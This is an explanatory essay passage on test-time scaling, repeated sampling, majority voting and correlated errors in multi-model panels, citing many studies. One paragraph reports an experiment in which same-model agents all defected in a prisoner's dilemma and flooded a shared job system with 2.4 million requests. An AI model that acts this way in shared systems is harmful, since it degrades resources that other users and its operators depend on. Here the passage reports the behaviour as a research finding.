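The content of a model's thinking accounts for only part of the benefit. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking at all, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length itself mattered. The filler contains no information about any answer and only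 gives the model more computation before it answers.

On the first set of questions, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never did as well as real reasoning. Much of the remaining benefit of reasoning came from related facts that the model recalled. When Gekhman and colleagues extracted a short list of those facts, removed statements that gave the answer away, and ran the model again with thinking turned off, the list recovered most of the gain by making stored information easier to use, as the notes about the coin did.

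*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that thinking can still give better results than not thinking on questions that depend on stored facts, but that the gains level off as the model thinks longer. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model's internal state identifies the right answer perfectly, but the model is very unlikely to write it even once in many samples.

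Reasoning also cannot replace missing evidence. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies the data processing inequality to diagnosing pupils' misconceptions in algebra. If two misconceptions lead to the same wrong answer, a model cannot tell them apart by reasoning about that answer, though it might by asking the pupil another question.

### One instance can also think for longer

A debate, a critique or a relay of drafts adds computation on the same evidence, so it can help in the way that the relay of two-item readers helped with the coin. The sceptic can accept this and still argue that it doesn't justify using several instances. One instance could have written both notes about the coin and then used them, as the three readers did. The gains that Calderon and Gekhman report came from single instances that thought before answering. A developer who wants more computation can raise one instance's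 thinking budget, which avoids passing summaries between contexts and having a second instance read the question again.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi distinguishes three ways to use extra computation. "More samples" means making independent calls and combining their answers with a fixed rule, such as majority voting. "More thinking" means running a single thread in which later calls read only that thread's earlier outputs. "More agents" means that at least one call reads what another thread wrote. Any of the three might help a model use more of the information it holds. The case for more agents in particular requires evidence that reading another thread's output helps more than using the same amount of computation in one of the other two ways.

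For work that has to be done in order, long thinking also has a mathematical advantage over many short answers. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, runs its whole stack of layers once for each token it produces. Because the number of layers is fixed, one run can carry out only a fixed number of successive steps, however long the input is. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same kind of limit applies to any procedure that uses a constant number of runs. Each task therefore has a highest accuracy that such procedures can reach, called its ceiling. A chain of thought that grows with the input can exceed this ceiling because each new token adds a run that can build on the earlier ones.

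The researchers tested this on a harder problem related to the coin problem. The input is a list of rearrangements of five objects, with each rearrangement drawn from a set of sixty, and the task is to give their combined effect. Without written steps, the ceiling on accuracy is essentially the guessing rate, one in sixty. Small transformers trained to write down the running result after each step were right at every length tested, from 8 rearrangements to 128. When the researchers erased the written steps, the same models fell to guessing. Filler doesn't help here either. It lets a model do more work in parallel, which was enough to improve recall, but it doesn't let one step build on the result of another.

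A vote can't make up for missing steps. If a hundred two-item readers each guess the coin's final face from the original list, each is right half the time, and so is their majority. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) identifies problems about whether points in a network are connected where it takes exponentially many short chains of thought to match one long one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that on long sequences of simple operations, voting over short answers did much worse than thinking when both used the same number of tokens.

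These results are evidence against using many short calls, but they are much less informative about using several long ones, because the limit in *Ceiling of a Task* depends on how many runs can build on each other, not on how many instances take part. Five debaters can exceed that limit if each writes out long reasoning, and so can a single instance that does the same.

A longer thread also doesn't always make good use of its extra tokens. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that earlier work never showed off-the-shelf models producing better answers by revising previous ones than by starting afresh, and that such revision often brings no benefit. It reports that threads commonly fail by falling into an "attractor" instead of exploring new answers. Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model invents a fact during its reasoning, its final answer is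 more likely to be wrong.

An instance that continues after inventing a fact still has that fact in its context, whereas a new instance given only the original question starts without it. This advantage of starting again comes from what each call reads, not from how much computation it performs. It requires no communication between instances, so a plain vote among independent answers keeps it too. A debate loses some of it once the instances read each other's drafts.

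## What repeated sampling and voting recover

A model's weights and prompt determine the probability of each answer it might write, and each call samples one answer from those probabilities. Suppose every question has two options, equally likely to be correct, and the model always gives the correct one a probability of 60%. Someone who could read the probabilities directly would know every answer, gaining one bit of information per question. A single sampled answer is wrong 40% of the time and provides only about 0.03 bits. Five sampled answers together provide about 0.13 bits.

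So several answers from one model can carry more information than one answer, as the imperfect messages do in the coin example, but never more than the weights and prompt contain.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result about such votes in 1785. Suppose an odd number of jurors vote on a question with two possible answers, each juror is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If p is below one half, the majority is right less often, and its accuracy approaches zero.

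With five voters who are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

If five voters are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. Accuracy rises to 85% with 25 voters and to about 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32% with five voters and 15% with 25.

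Human jurors talk to each other and read the same newspapers, so their errors are rarely independent. Samples from one model come closer to independence, at least on a single question, because the software makes separate random draws for each. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that had attempted each of 500 maths problems 256 times per session, over five sessions. Once they allowed for the difficulty of each problem, attempts from the same session were almost uncorrelated (0.0007). Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tended to get right on the same passes through a benchmark. No such groups appeared in twelve runs with separate draws for every answer. They appeared only when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed (the number that sets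 the software's random draws) or the same worked examples in the prompt.

The assumption that a sample is more likely to be right than wrong (p > 1/2) fails on some questions, and every sample on a given question has the same p. Across a benchmark, two samples are therefore wrong on the same questions much more often than chance would predict, even though the samples for each question are drawn independently. The correlation between their errors was 0.40 in Bay and Yearick's data. Different models can also make correlated errors because they learned from much the same text.

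### When there are more than two possible answers

Most maths problems have many possible wrong answers, and the right one can win a vote with well under half the votes. Choi and colleagues prove a bound for this case. Let K be the number of possible answers and N the number of votes. The margin, Δ, is the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the likeliest wrong one. If N is greater than K/Δ², then

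P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

The proof compares each answer's share of the votes with its true probability. A wrong answer can tie or beat the right one only if their two shares differ from their true probabilities by a combined total of at least Δ. A standard inequality limits the probability of a difference that large, which falls as N grows.

Suppose a model gives four possible answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is right. The margin between the right answer and the most likely wrong one is 0.1, so the bound gives no guarantee until there are more than 400 votes. With 3,600 votes, it guarantees the right answer at least 98% of the time. Actual accuracy is much higher than the bound, and 100 votes would already pick the right answer about 88% of the time. The bound is more useful for showing that accuracy depends on the margin. Even if a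 model is right only 40% of the time, a large vote can pick the right answer nearly every time, as long as each wrong answer is less likely than the right one.

The theorem assumes that the right answer is the most likely one. If a wrong answer is the most likely, the same mathematics implies that it will win given enough votes. For example, a model that answers the treasure chest problem with 665 in 40% of samples and 595 in 30% will return 665 more reliably as the number of votes grows.

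How often voting helps depends on whether wrong answers differ from one another, as Wang and colleagues hypothesized they would when they introduced self-consistency. In their tests of 2022 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, a vote among 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% and that of one version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. The much weaker UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%, and it scored zero with or without the vote on a task that involved joining the last letters of words.

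Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had given to its line of reasoning. With PaLM on GSM8K, weighting by the unadjusted probabilities scored 59.9%. Adjusting them for length raised the score to 74.1%, about the same as the plain count. The adjusted probabilities of good and bad solutions were close together, so the votes had similar weights. Counting how often each answer recurred revealed a preference for certain answers that the probability of any one solution didn't show.

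Bay and Yearick's data also support the scattering hypothesis. Llama-3.2-1B gave the right answer in more than half of its samples on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%. Voting therefore raised accuracy from about 27% for a single sample to 45%. More than half of the problems that voting got right were ones the model usually got wrong.

### Coverage and selection

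*Coverage* is the share of questions for which at least one of several samples is correct. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of n samples is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 100% as n grows for any p above zero. But a pipeline usually has to return one answer, and choosing it is a separate problem, which Bay and Yearick call selection. They prove that as n grows, the accuracy of a vote converges on the share of questions where the model's most common answer is correct. On questions where the most common answer is wrong but the right one sometimes appears, coverage approaches 100% while the vote's accuracy approaches zero.

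A benchmark usually mixes questions a model tends to get right with questions it tends to get wrong, so the accuracy of a majority vote can rise at first and then fall as more samples are added. This happens, for example, when a model answers two-option questions and each independent sample is right with probability 0.9 on half of them and 0.4 on the other half.

| Samples per question | Vote, easier half | Vote, harder half | Vote, all questions | Coverage, all questions |
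|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 97% | 35% | 66% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 32% | 65% | 96% |
| 25 | 100% | 15% | 58% | 100% |

With three samples, the gains on the easier half slightly outweigh the losses on the harder half. With more samples, the easier half can barely improve further, while the harder half keeps getting worse.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to 10,000 times on each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They tested several methods for choosing an answer from the samples, including voting and scoring by a separately trained model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

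Coverage is more useful in practice when there is a way to check which answers are correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. Each project's tests could identify the working fixes, so the higher coverage meant a higher score.

Coverage can also overstate a model's ability. Random guessing on four-option questions would cover 99.7% of them in twenty tries. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems in one attempt but covered 57% in 10,000. Many of those answers are small whole numbers, so some successes were probably lucky guesses. On programming contest problems, whose solutions are much harder to guess, no Pythia model solved any in 10,000 attempts.

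### Sampling and voting with reasoning models

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in the first three difficulty tiers in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. This rules out the possibility that GPT-5 occasionally solves a large share of the unsolved problems, but not that it solves some very rarely. If GPT-5 solved a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, 100 runs would still miss it about 90% of the time.

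The same article reports that those 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model had solved in any run. Sixteen runs of ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison with web search, solved 14 such problems. Epoch AI thinks search explains the difference, since some of the problems require obscure published results. If so, outside evidence led to more new solutions than repeated attempts did.

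Different weights can also raise the limit on coverage. In a single run, GPT-5.2 Pro solved four problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier that no earlier run of any model had solved, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that its successor, GPT-5.4, solved 38% of that tier at least once in ten runs, at a time when all models together had solved 42%.

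Training can also lower coverage. To make a model better at reasoning, developers often train it on worked solutions, which makes similar solutions more likely. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes several studies in which single-answer accuracy rose after such training while coverage over many samples fell. Such training may also be one reason voting adds less than it did in 2022. If it concentrates a model's probability on the most likely answer, one call will usually return the answer that a vote would have picked.

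*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains from voting with modern models level off early, and that accuracy sometimes falls at high sample counts. It attributes the falls to extra samples adding noise on problems the model had already solved. That seems doubtful, because when the right answer is the model's most likely one, extra independent votes make it more likely to win. The falls more likely come from the questions in the harder half of the table above.

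A strong model can leave few errors for a vote to correct. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) sampled five answers to each of 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam. GPT-5's first answers were right 97.3% of the time, and voting raised this to 99.0%. Two small models started at 58.7% and 63.9% and gained 3.9 and 4.9 points. For the weaker of the two, the vote corrected 98 wrong first answers but replaced 58 right ones with wrong ones.

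Ku describes the errors of the frontier models as deterministic. This is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5 result, where the vote corrected 18 of about 28 wrong first answers and made no correct answer wrong. But GPT-5 had scored 98.8% in a separate run with one answer per question, so most of its apparent gain from voting may be due to an unusually poor set of first answers or to some difference between the two runs.

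### Random slips and stable misconceptions

Voting removes errors that vary from one sample to the next, such as copying the wrong number or dropping a minus sign, but not errors that most samples repeat. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" if the model gives the same wrong answer by default and in all 15 random samples, so a vote among those samples can't correct it.

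In tests by Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had a single-answer accuracy of 81.4% on arithmetic and 78.7% on professional medicine questions. A vote among five samples raised arithmetic to 99.0% but medicine to only 79.4%. Condorcet's formula would predict about 95% for arithmetic and 93% for medicine if the model were equally likely to get every question right. Arithmetic accuracy was higher than predicted, presumably because the wrong numbers rarely matched each other. Medicine accuracy was much lower, which suggests that most of the errors were on questions where the model nearly always chose the same wrong option. On the same medical questions, a vote raised Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 82.0%, so how consistently a model repeats its errors depends on the model as well as the subject.

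Near-unanimous votes can be unreliable. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. Each participant sampled OpenAI models 50 times per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. At least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini gave less consistent answers and was slightly more accurate overall.

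These are 2025 models, and the participants wrote their own prompts, so the exact rates may differ for other models and prompts. An exploratory check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7 showed similar overconfidence. Agreement still correlated with correctness for every model and benchmark that Ding tested, but only weakly (0.20 to 0.59).

Some stable errors have little to do with the subject of the question. Llama-3.2-1B chose option "A" for 81% of the multiple-choice questions in Ali's test. More votes on the same prompt would only repeat that preference. If each voter received the options in a different order, "A" would stand for different answers, and those errors would be less likely to fall on the same one.

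The reshuffling would not remove a genuine misconception, but more reasoning within each sample may correct it. In Ding's study, 28% of gpt-4.1-mini's high-agreement answers were wrong when it was prompted to reason step by step, compared with 39% when it was prompted to answer directly.

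## Shared training data and shared errors

More samples from one model will mostly repeat any misconception it has, but another model may not share it. This is the usual argument for building a panel out of several models instead of many copies of one. The information-theoretic argument against copies doesn't apply to such a panel, because a second model's weights are evidence that the first model lacks. How much that evidence helps depends on whether the two models get different questions wrong. If they have *correlated errors*, meaning they tend to get the same questions wrong, often in the same way, a vote between them corrects few mistakes.

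### Why errors coincide

Instances with the same weights and prompt tend to repeat the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this using Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. After subtracting each model's average error on each question, it found almost no correlation between the remaining errors of two samples (−0.010 to 0.032, depending on the model). Averaging more samples therefore reduces the random variation between them but not the model's average error on the question, which may be large.

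The average errors of different models were strongly correlated, at 0.83 across 105 pairs of models, or about 0.65 with measures that give less weight to a few questions with extreme magnitudes. Combining 15 models with independent average errors would shrink the error by a factor of √15, or about 3.9, but in one of the paper's analyses, combining the models did not reduce the error.

Models from different companies could make the same errors for several reasons. Their training text overlaps, since large developers all use much of the public web. If a popular web page gives the wrong year for a shipwreck and hundreds of other pages copy it, three companies' models may all learn the error. Developers also tune their models in similar ways, commonly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Some models start from the same base model, which one company releases and others train further.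 A question can also be so hard or badly written that models with nothing in common get it wrong.

### How often wrong models agree

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of over 350 models. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random picks |
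|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The rate for random picks is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed, which is unsurprising if one is an extension of the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

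On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Pairs with neither in common still agreed roughly 40% of the time, so most of the agreement beyond what random picks would produce doesn't depend on a shared company or architecture. Agreement also rose with accuracy and was highest when both models were accurate. Replacing weak models with strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more alike.

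Shared errors also affect developers who use one model to grade another, because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge.

### Whether training data is the cause

Models may make the same mistakes because they learned from the same text. The data are compatible with that but don't establish it, because Kim and colleagues compared existing models. Isolating the cause would require training models on different text while keeping everything else the same.

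The 33% figure assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which exam writers try to avoid. If one wrong option attracts 70% of the people who get a question wrong and the other two attract 15% each, two people who err independently will choose the same wrong option 53.5% of the time, even if they went to different schools and read different books.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline in tests of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong answer. They also measured how differently the two models write by comparing how well their texts compress together and separately. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 among the pairs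 that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike.

Even this doesn't isolate the effect of training text. The baseline removes the effect of wrong answers that models in general tend to choose, which would include a mistake that every model learned from the web. The baseline also doesn't fully adjust for some questions being harder than others.

Wrong answer keys are another possible cause of shared errors. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same error. Accurate models make few real errors, so bad keys account for a larger share of their apparent errors, which may explain some of the extra agreement between strong models. On the Fermi estimates, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error on each question by only about 5%, so bad keys weren't the main cause there.

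If a shared base model or training history were the main cause of shared errors, related models should share many more errors than unrelated ones. The evidence is mixed. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that models with the same pretraining lineage agreed on errors 42.0% of the time and models with different lineages 43.9%, though only ten pairs shared a lineage. The study of Fermi estimates found no clear difference either. But *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) reported correlations on medical exam questions of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families.

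A null result here would not rule out training text as a cause of shared errors. Two developers whose models have separate lineages may still have used many of the same web pages, so these comparisons mostly test the effect of what related models share beyond the public web.

### The effective number of votes

For someone designing a panel, the size of the correlation matters more than its cause. A survey-sampling formula published by the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965 converts the correlation into an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent voters equivalent to the correlated panel.

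Give each judge a score of 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on one it gets right. Let v be the variance of one judge's scores and φ the average correlation between two judges' scores. The share of k judges who are wrong then has variance

(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For n independent judges, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

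A panel of k judges is worth k independent votes when the correlation φ between them is 0, and one vote when φ is 1. As k grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/φ, so even a low correlation limits what further judges can add.

| Judges | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.391 | φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

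The middle column uses the correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured among nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 9/4.128 = 2.18 votes.

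The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges were independent. On two similar datasets, the best judge was more accurate than the panel (84.2% versus 77.7%, and 91.2% versus 88.7%).

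Attempts to fix this mostly failed. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's accuracy by 0.2 points, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, raised it by 1.3 points.

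Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the annotators. When people split on whether two sentences contradict each other, the majority label is only the most common opinion, and in about half of the unanimous mistakes the judges answered "contradiction". But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. On a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, they were worth 1.99.

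*SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for smaller models that judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, while the best single judge scored 89.55% with a third as many calls. In both studies, though, the researchers could identify the best judge only because they had the correct answers. A developer without labelled examples might pick a weaker judge, and the panel would then look better by comparison.

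### What the vote count leaves out

The formula describes how much the votes vary, not how accurate the panel is. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as a panel grows, its error rate on two-option questions approaches the probability that shared causes make its members more likely to be wrong than right. If that never happens, correlation only slows the fall in the error rate as members are added.

For example, suppose each member of a panel is right 90% of the time on the easier half of the questions and 55% of the time on the harder half, with independent errors on any given question. The correlation across questions is then about 0.15, which limits the panel to 6.5 effective votes. A large enough panel will still be right almost every time. If members are right only 40% of the time on the harder half, the limit is 3.6 votes and, as with repeated samples, a large panel does worse than a single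 member. A developer can't tell from the number of effective votes which of these situations applies.

The same caution applies to samples from one model. The correlation of 0.40 that Bay and Yearick measured implies that any number of samples is worth at most 2.5 independent votes, but voting still improved accuracy substantially. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that voting can succeed despite such a correlation when the wrong answers are scattered across different options.

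Turkmen and colleagues give a formula for the error that remains however many models join a panel. They assume that a model's performance on a question combines a factor common to all models with a private one, and that the model is wrong when the combination falls below a threshold. As the panel grows, the private factors average out, but the common one doesn't. If every model has accuracy α and the correlation between their underlying performance is ρ, the lowest achievable error rate is

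Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. On their medical questions, ρ averaged 0.55. For models that are each right 80% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.842, dividing by √0.55 gives −1.135, and Φ(−1.135) is 0.128. An infinitely large panel would therefore still be wrong 12.8% of the time, even with the best possible rule for combining its votes. At ρ = 0.2 the floor would be 3.0%.

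In this model, a correlated panel lowers the error rate from its members' 20% to 12.8%, but no further. The calculation assumes that all the models are equally accurate, which the models in real panels rarely are. Its ρ differs from Kish's φ, which compares right and wrong answers directly and is lower for the same models.

A panel can also require more or fewer votes than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a similar model to votes from 28 language models on four tasks. It then used the fitted model to choose how many votes to require when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it. Assuming that errors are independent can lead to the wrong threshold.

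### Two harder cases to interpret

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, without search access, on 305 four-option questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help.

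That is true only for someone who already knows which model is best. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten percentage points above their average of 74.6%. A developer who had to pick a model at random would have done better, on average, by polling all 15.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 people guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one of them would be right on 98.7%. The figure on its own is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers. Some of the shared failures also had little to do with misconceptions. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models hadn't received, one depended on a 2024 court ruling that probably came too late for their training data, and one had a contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)".

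In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between models. Spiro describes the three as effectively one oracle with some noise.

Forecasters who share no misconceptions can still have highly correlated errors by this measure. Suppose two people forecast fair coin flips, and their probabilities of heads vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of ten points. Both forecasts are too low when a coin lands heads and too high when it lands tails, so their errors correlate at 0.96.

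Surprising outcomes therefore explain some of the correlation, but probably not all of it. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus community also had a lower mean squared error than the best model (0.084 compared with 0.161), though its members could follow the news while the models worked from a short background text.

Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar tuning and similar architecture as causes but doesn't separate their effects. The models' biases resembled those of people who made forecasts before ChatGPT's release, as one would expect if models inherited them from human writing, but the correlation of 0.87 was calculated across only five topics.

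### The same choice on open-ended tasks

Instances of one model can also make the same choices when there is no right answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them named their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

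Similar behavior did more harm in other cases. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could have coordinated through messages, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players gain by betraying a partner but lose if everyone does it, the agents all defected at once and lowered their total reward. Agents managing jobs on a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted.

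Random sampling evidently varied the agents' wording more than their plans. A pipeline that runs 30 instances on the same prompt to explore many ideas may therefore get far fewer than 30. Giving each instance a different assignment would be an easy remedy, since the similarity came from similar contexts as well as shared weights. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

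### Whether mixing models helps

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why a varied panel might do better. They consider a reader who has the question but not the models' weights, and ask how much the panel's outputs reduce that reader's uncertainty about the answer. Each output adds only what earlier ones didn't provide, so an instance that repeats another's reasoning adds almost nothing. They call each non-redundant source an *effective channel*.

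If each channel has an independent probability α of uncovering any missing piece of evidence, then at most (1 − α)ᴷ of the uncertainty remains after K channels. With α = 0.3, at most 49% remains after two channels and 24% after four. Sixteen instances that amount to only two channels have the same 49% bound as two. Because this is a worst-case bound, a higher K gives a varied panel a better guarantee but doesn't prove that it will extract more information than a uniform one.

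Yang and colleagues estimate the number of channels without an answer key by converting each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and comparing the embeddings. Their measure, K*, is 2 raised to the entropy of the eigenvalues of the normalised similarity matrix. For two outputs with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.469 bits, and K* is 1.38. K* would be 1 if the two outputs were identical and 2 if they were unrelated.

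The experiments used three small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. Sixteen instances of the same model with the same prompt scored 65.3% by voting, averaged over seven benchmarks. Two instances that differed in both model and assigned persona scored 67.7%. But the 65.3% is also an average over separate runs of the three models, including the weakest, so the result doesn't show that a mixture beats sixteen copies of the best model.

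K* also doesn't reliably indicate which kind of variety is useful. On a set of science questions, giving the voters different personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 but accuracy by only 0.2 points, while using different models raised K* only to 1.25 but accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas may mostly change how an answer reads. Tieman and Markou likewise found that their compression measure predicted which models shared errors, but differences in meaning, as measured by embeddings, barely did.

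Turkmen and colleagues compared mixed panels with stronger baselines. They proved that if errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. Because real errors are correlated, they added models one at a time, each time choosing the one that provided the most new information about the answer on a set of labelled questions. On medical questions, their best panel had five models from four developers and was wrong 16.3% of the time. The five most accurate models were wrong 17.0% of the time, and the best single model, GPT-5-chat, about 16.9%. Another method, which put more weight on avoiding redundancy, brought in weak models and levelled off at 17.3% error.

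Combining carefully chosen models gained about half a percentage point over the best model but used five times as many calls. Variety loses much of its potential benefit when the additional models are less accurate.

The same trade-off appears when a model merges drafts instead of counting votes. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* reported that a mixture of open models won 65.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, against 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. To test whether the variety of models was responsible, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, replaced the drafts from six different models with six drafts from the strongest of the six, WizardLM-2-8x22B, and kept the same model to merge them. The win rate was 65.7% with drafts from one model and 59.1% with the mixture. WizardLM alone scored 53.1%, and the other five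 scored between 25.4% and 43.9%.

In that test, a different model merged the drafts, so some of the gain over WizardLM alone may have come from the second model. Li and colleagues also had two versions of Google's small Gemma 2 model each write four drafts and merge them. One version's win rate rose from 76.7% to 78.5%, and the other's from 72.4% to 75.0%. These gains are better evidence that copies of one model can improve on a single draft, though the process took five model calls instead of one.

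Li and colleagues then tested mixtures under more favourable conditions, using three models that specialised in different areas: general knowledge, code and mathematics. Using only the best specialist for each task still beat all 13 mixtures on every task. When they combined the three tasks into one test, two of the mixtures scored higher, by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points. Across more than 200 experiments, better drafts and more varied drafts both improved the results, but the results were more sensitive to quality.

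Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied teams that talk before voting. In one set of exercises, four instances ranked items or candidates, and one of them had all the expert information in its prompt. The teams' error was 56% to 99% higher than that expert's would have been alone. Even when the teams were told who the expert was, their error was 59% to 82% higher, because the other instances tended to propose compromises. These teams used small models from 2024, and some were four copies of the same model.

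The researchers from Stanford, Emory and Apple also tested teams of four different, often newer models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They deliberately chose models of unequal ability.

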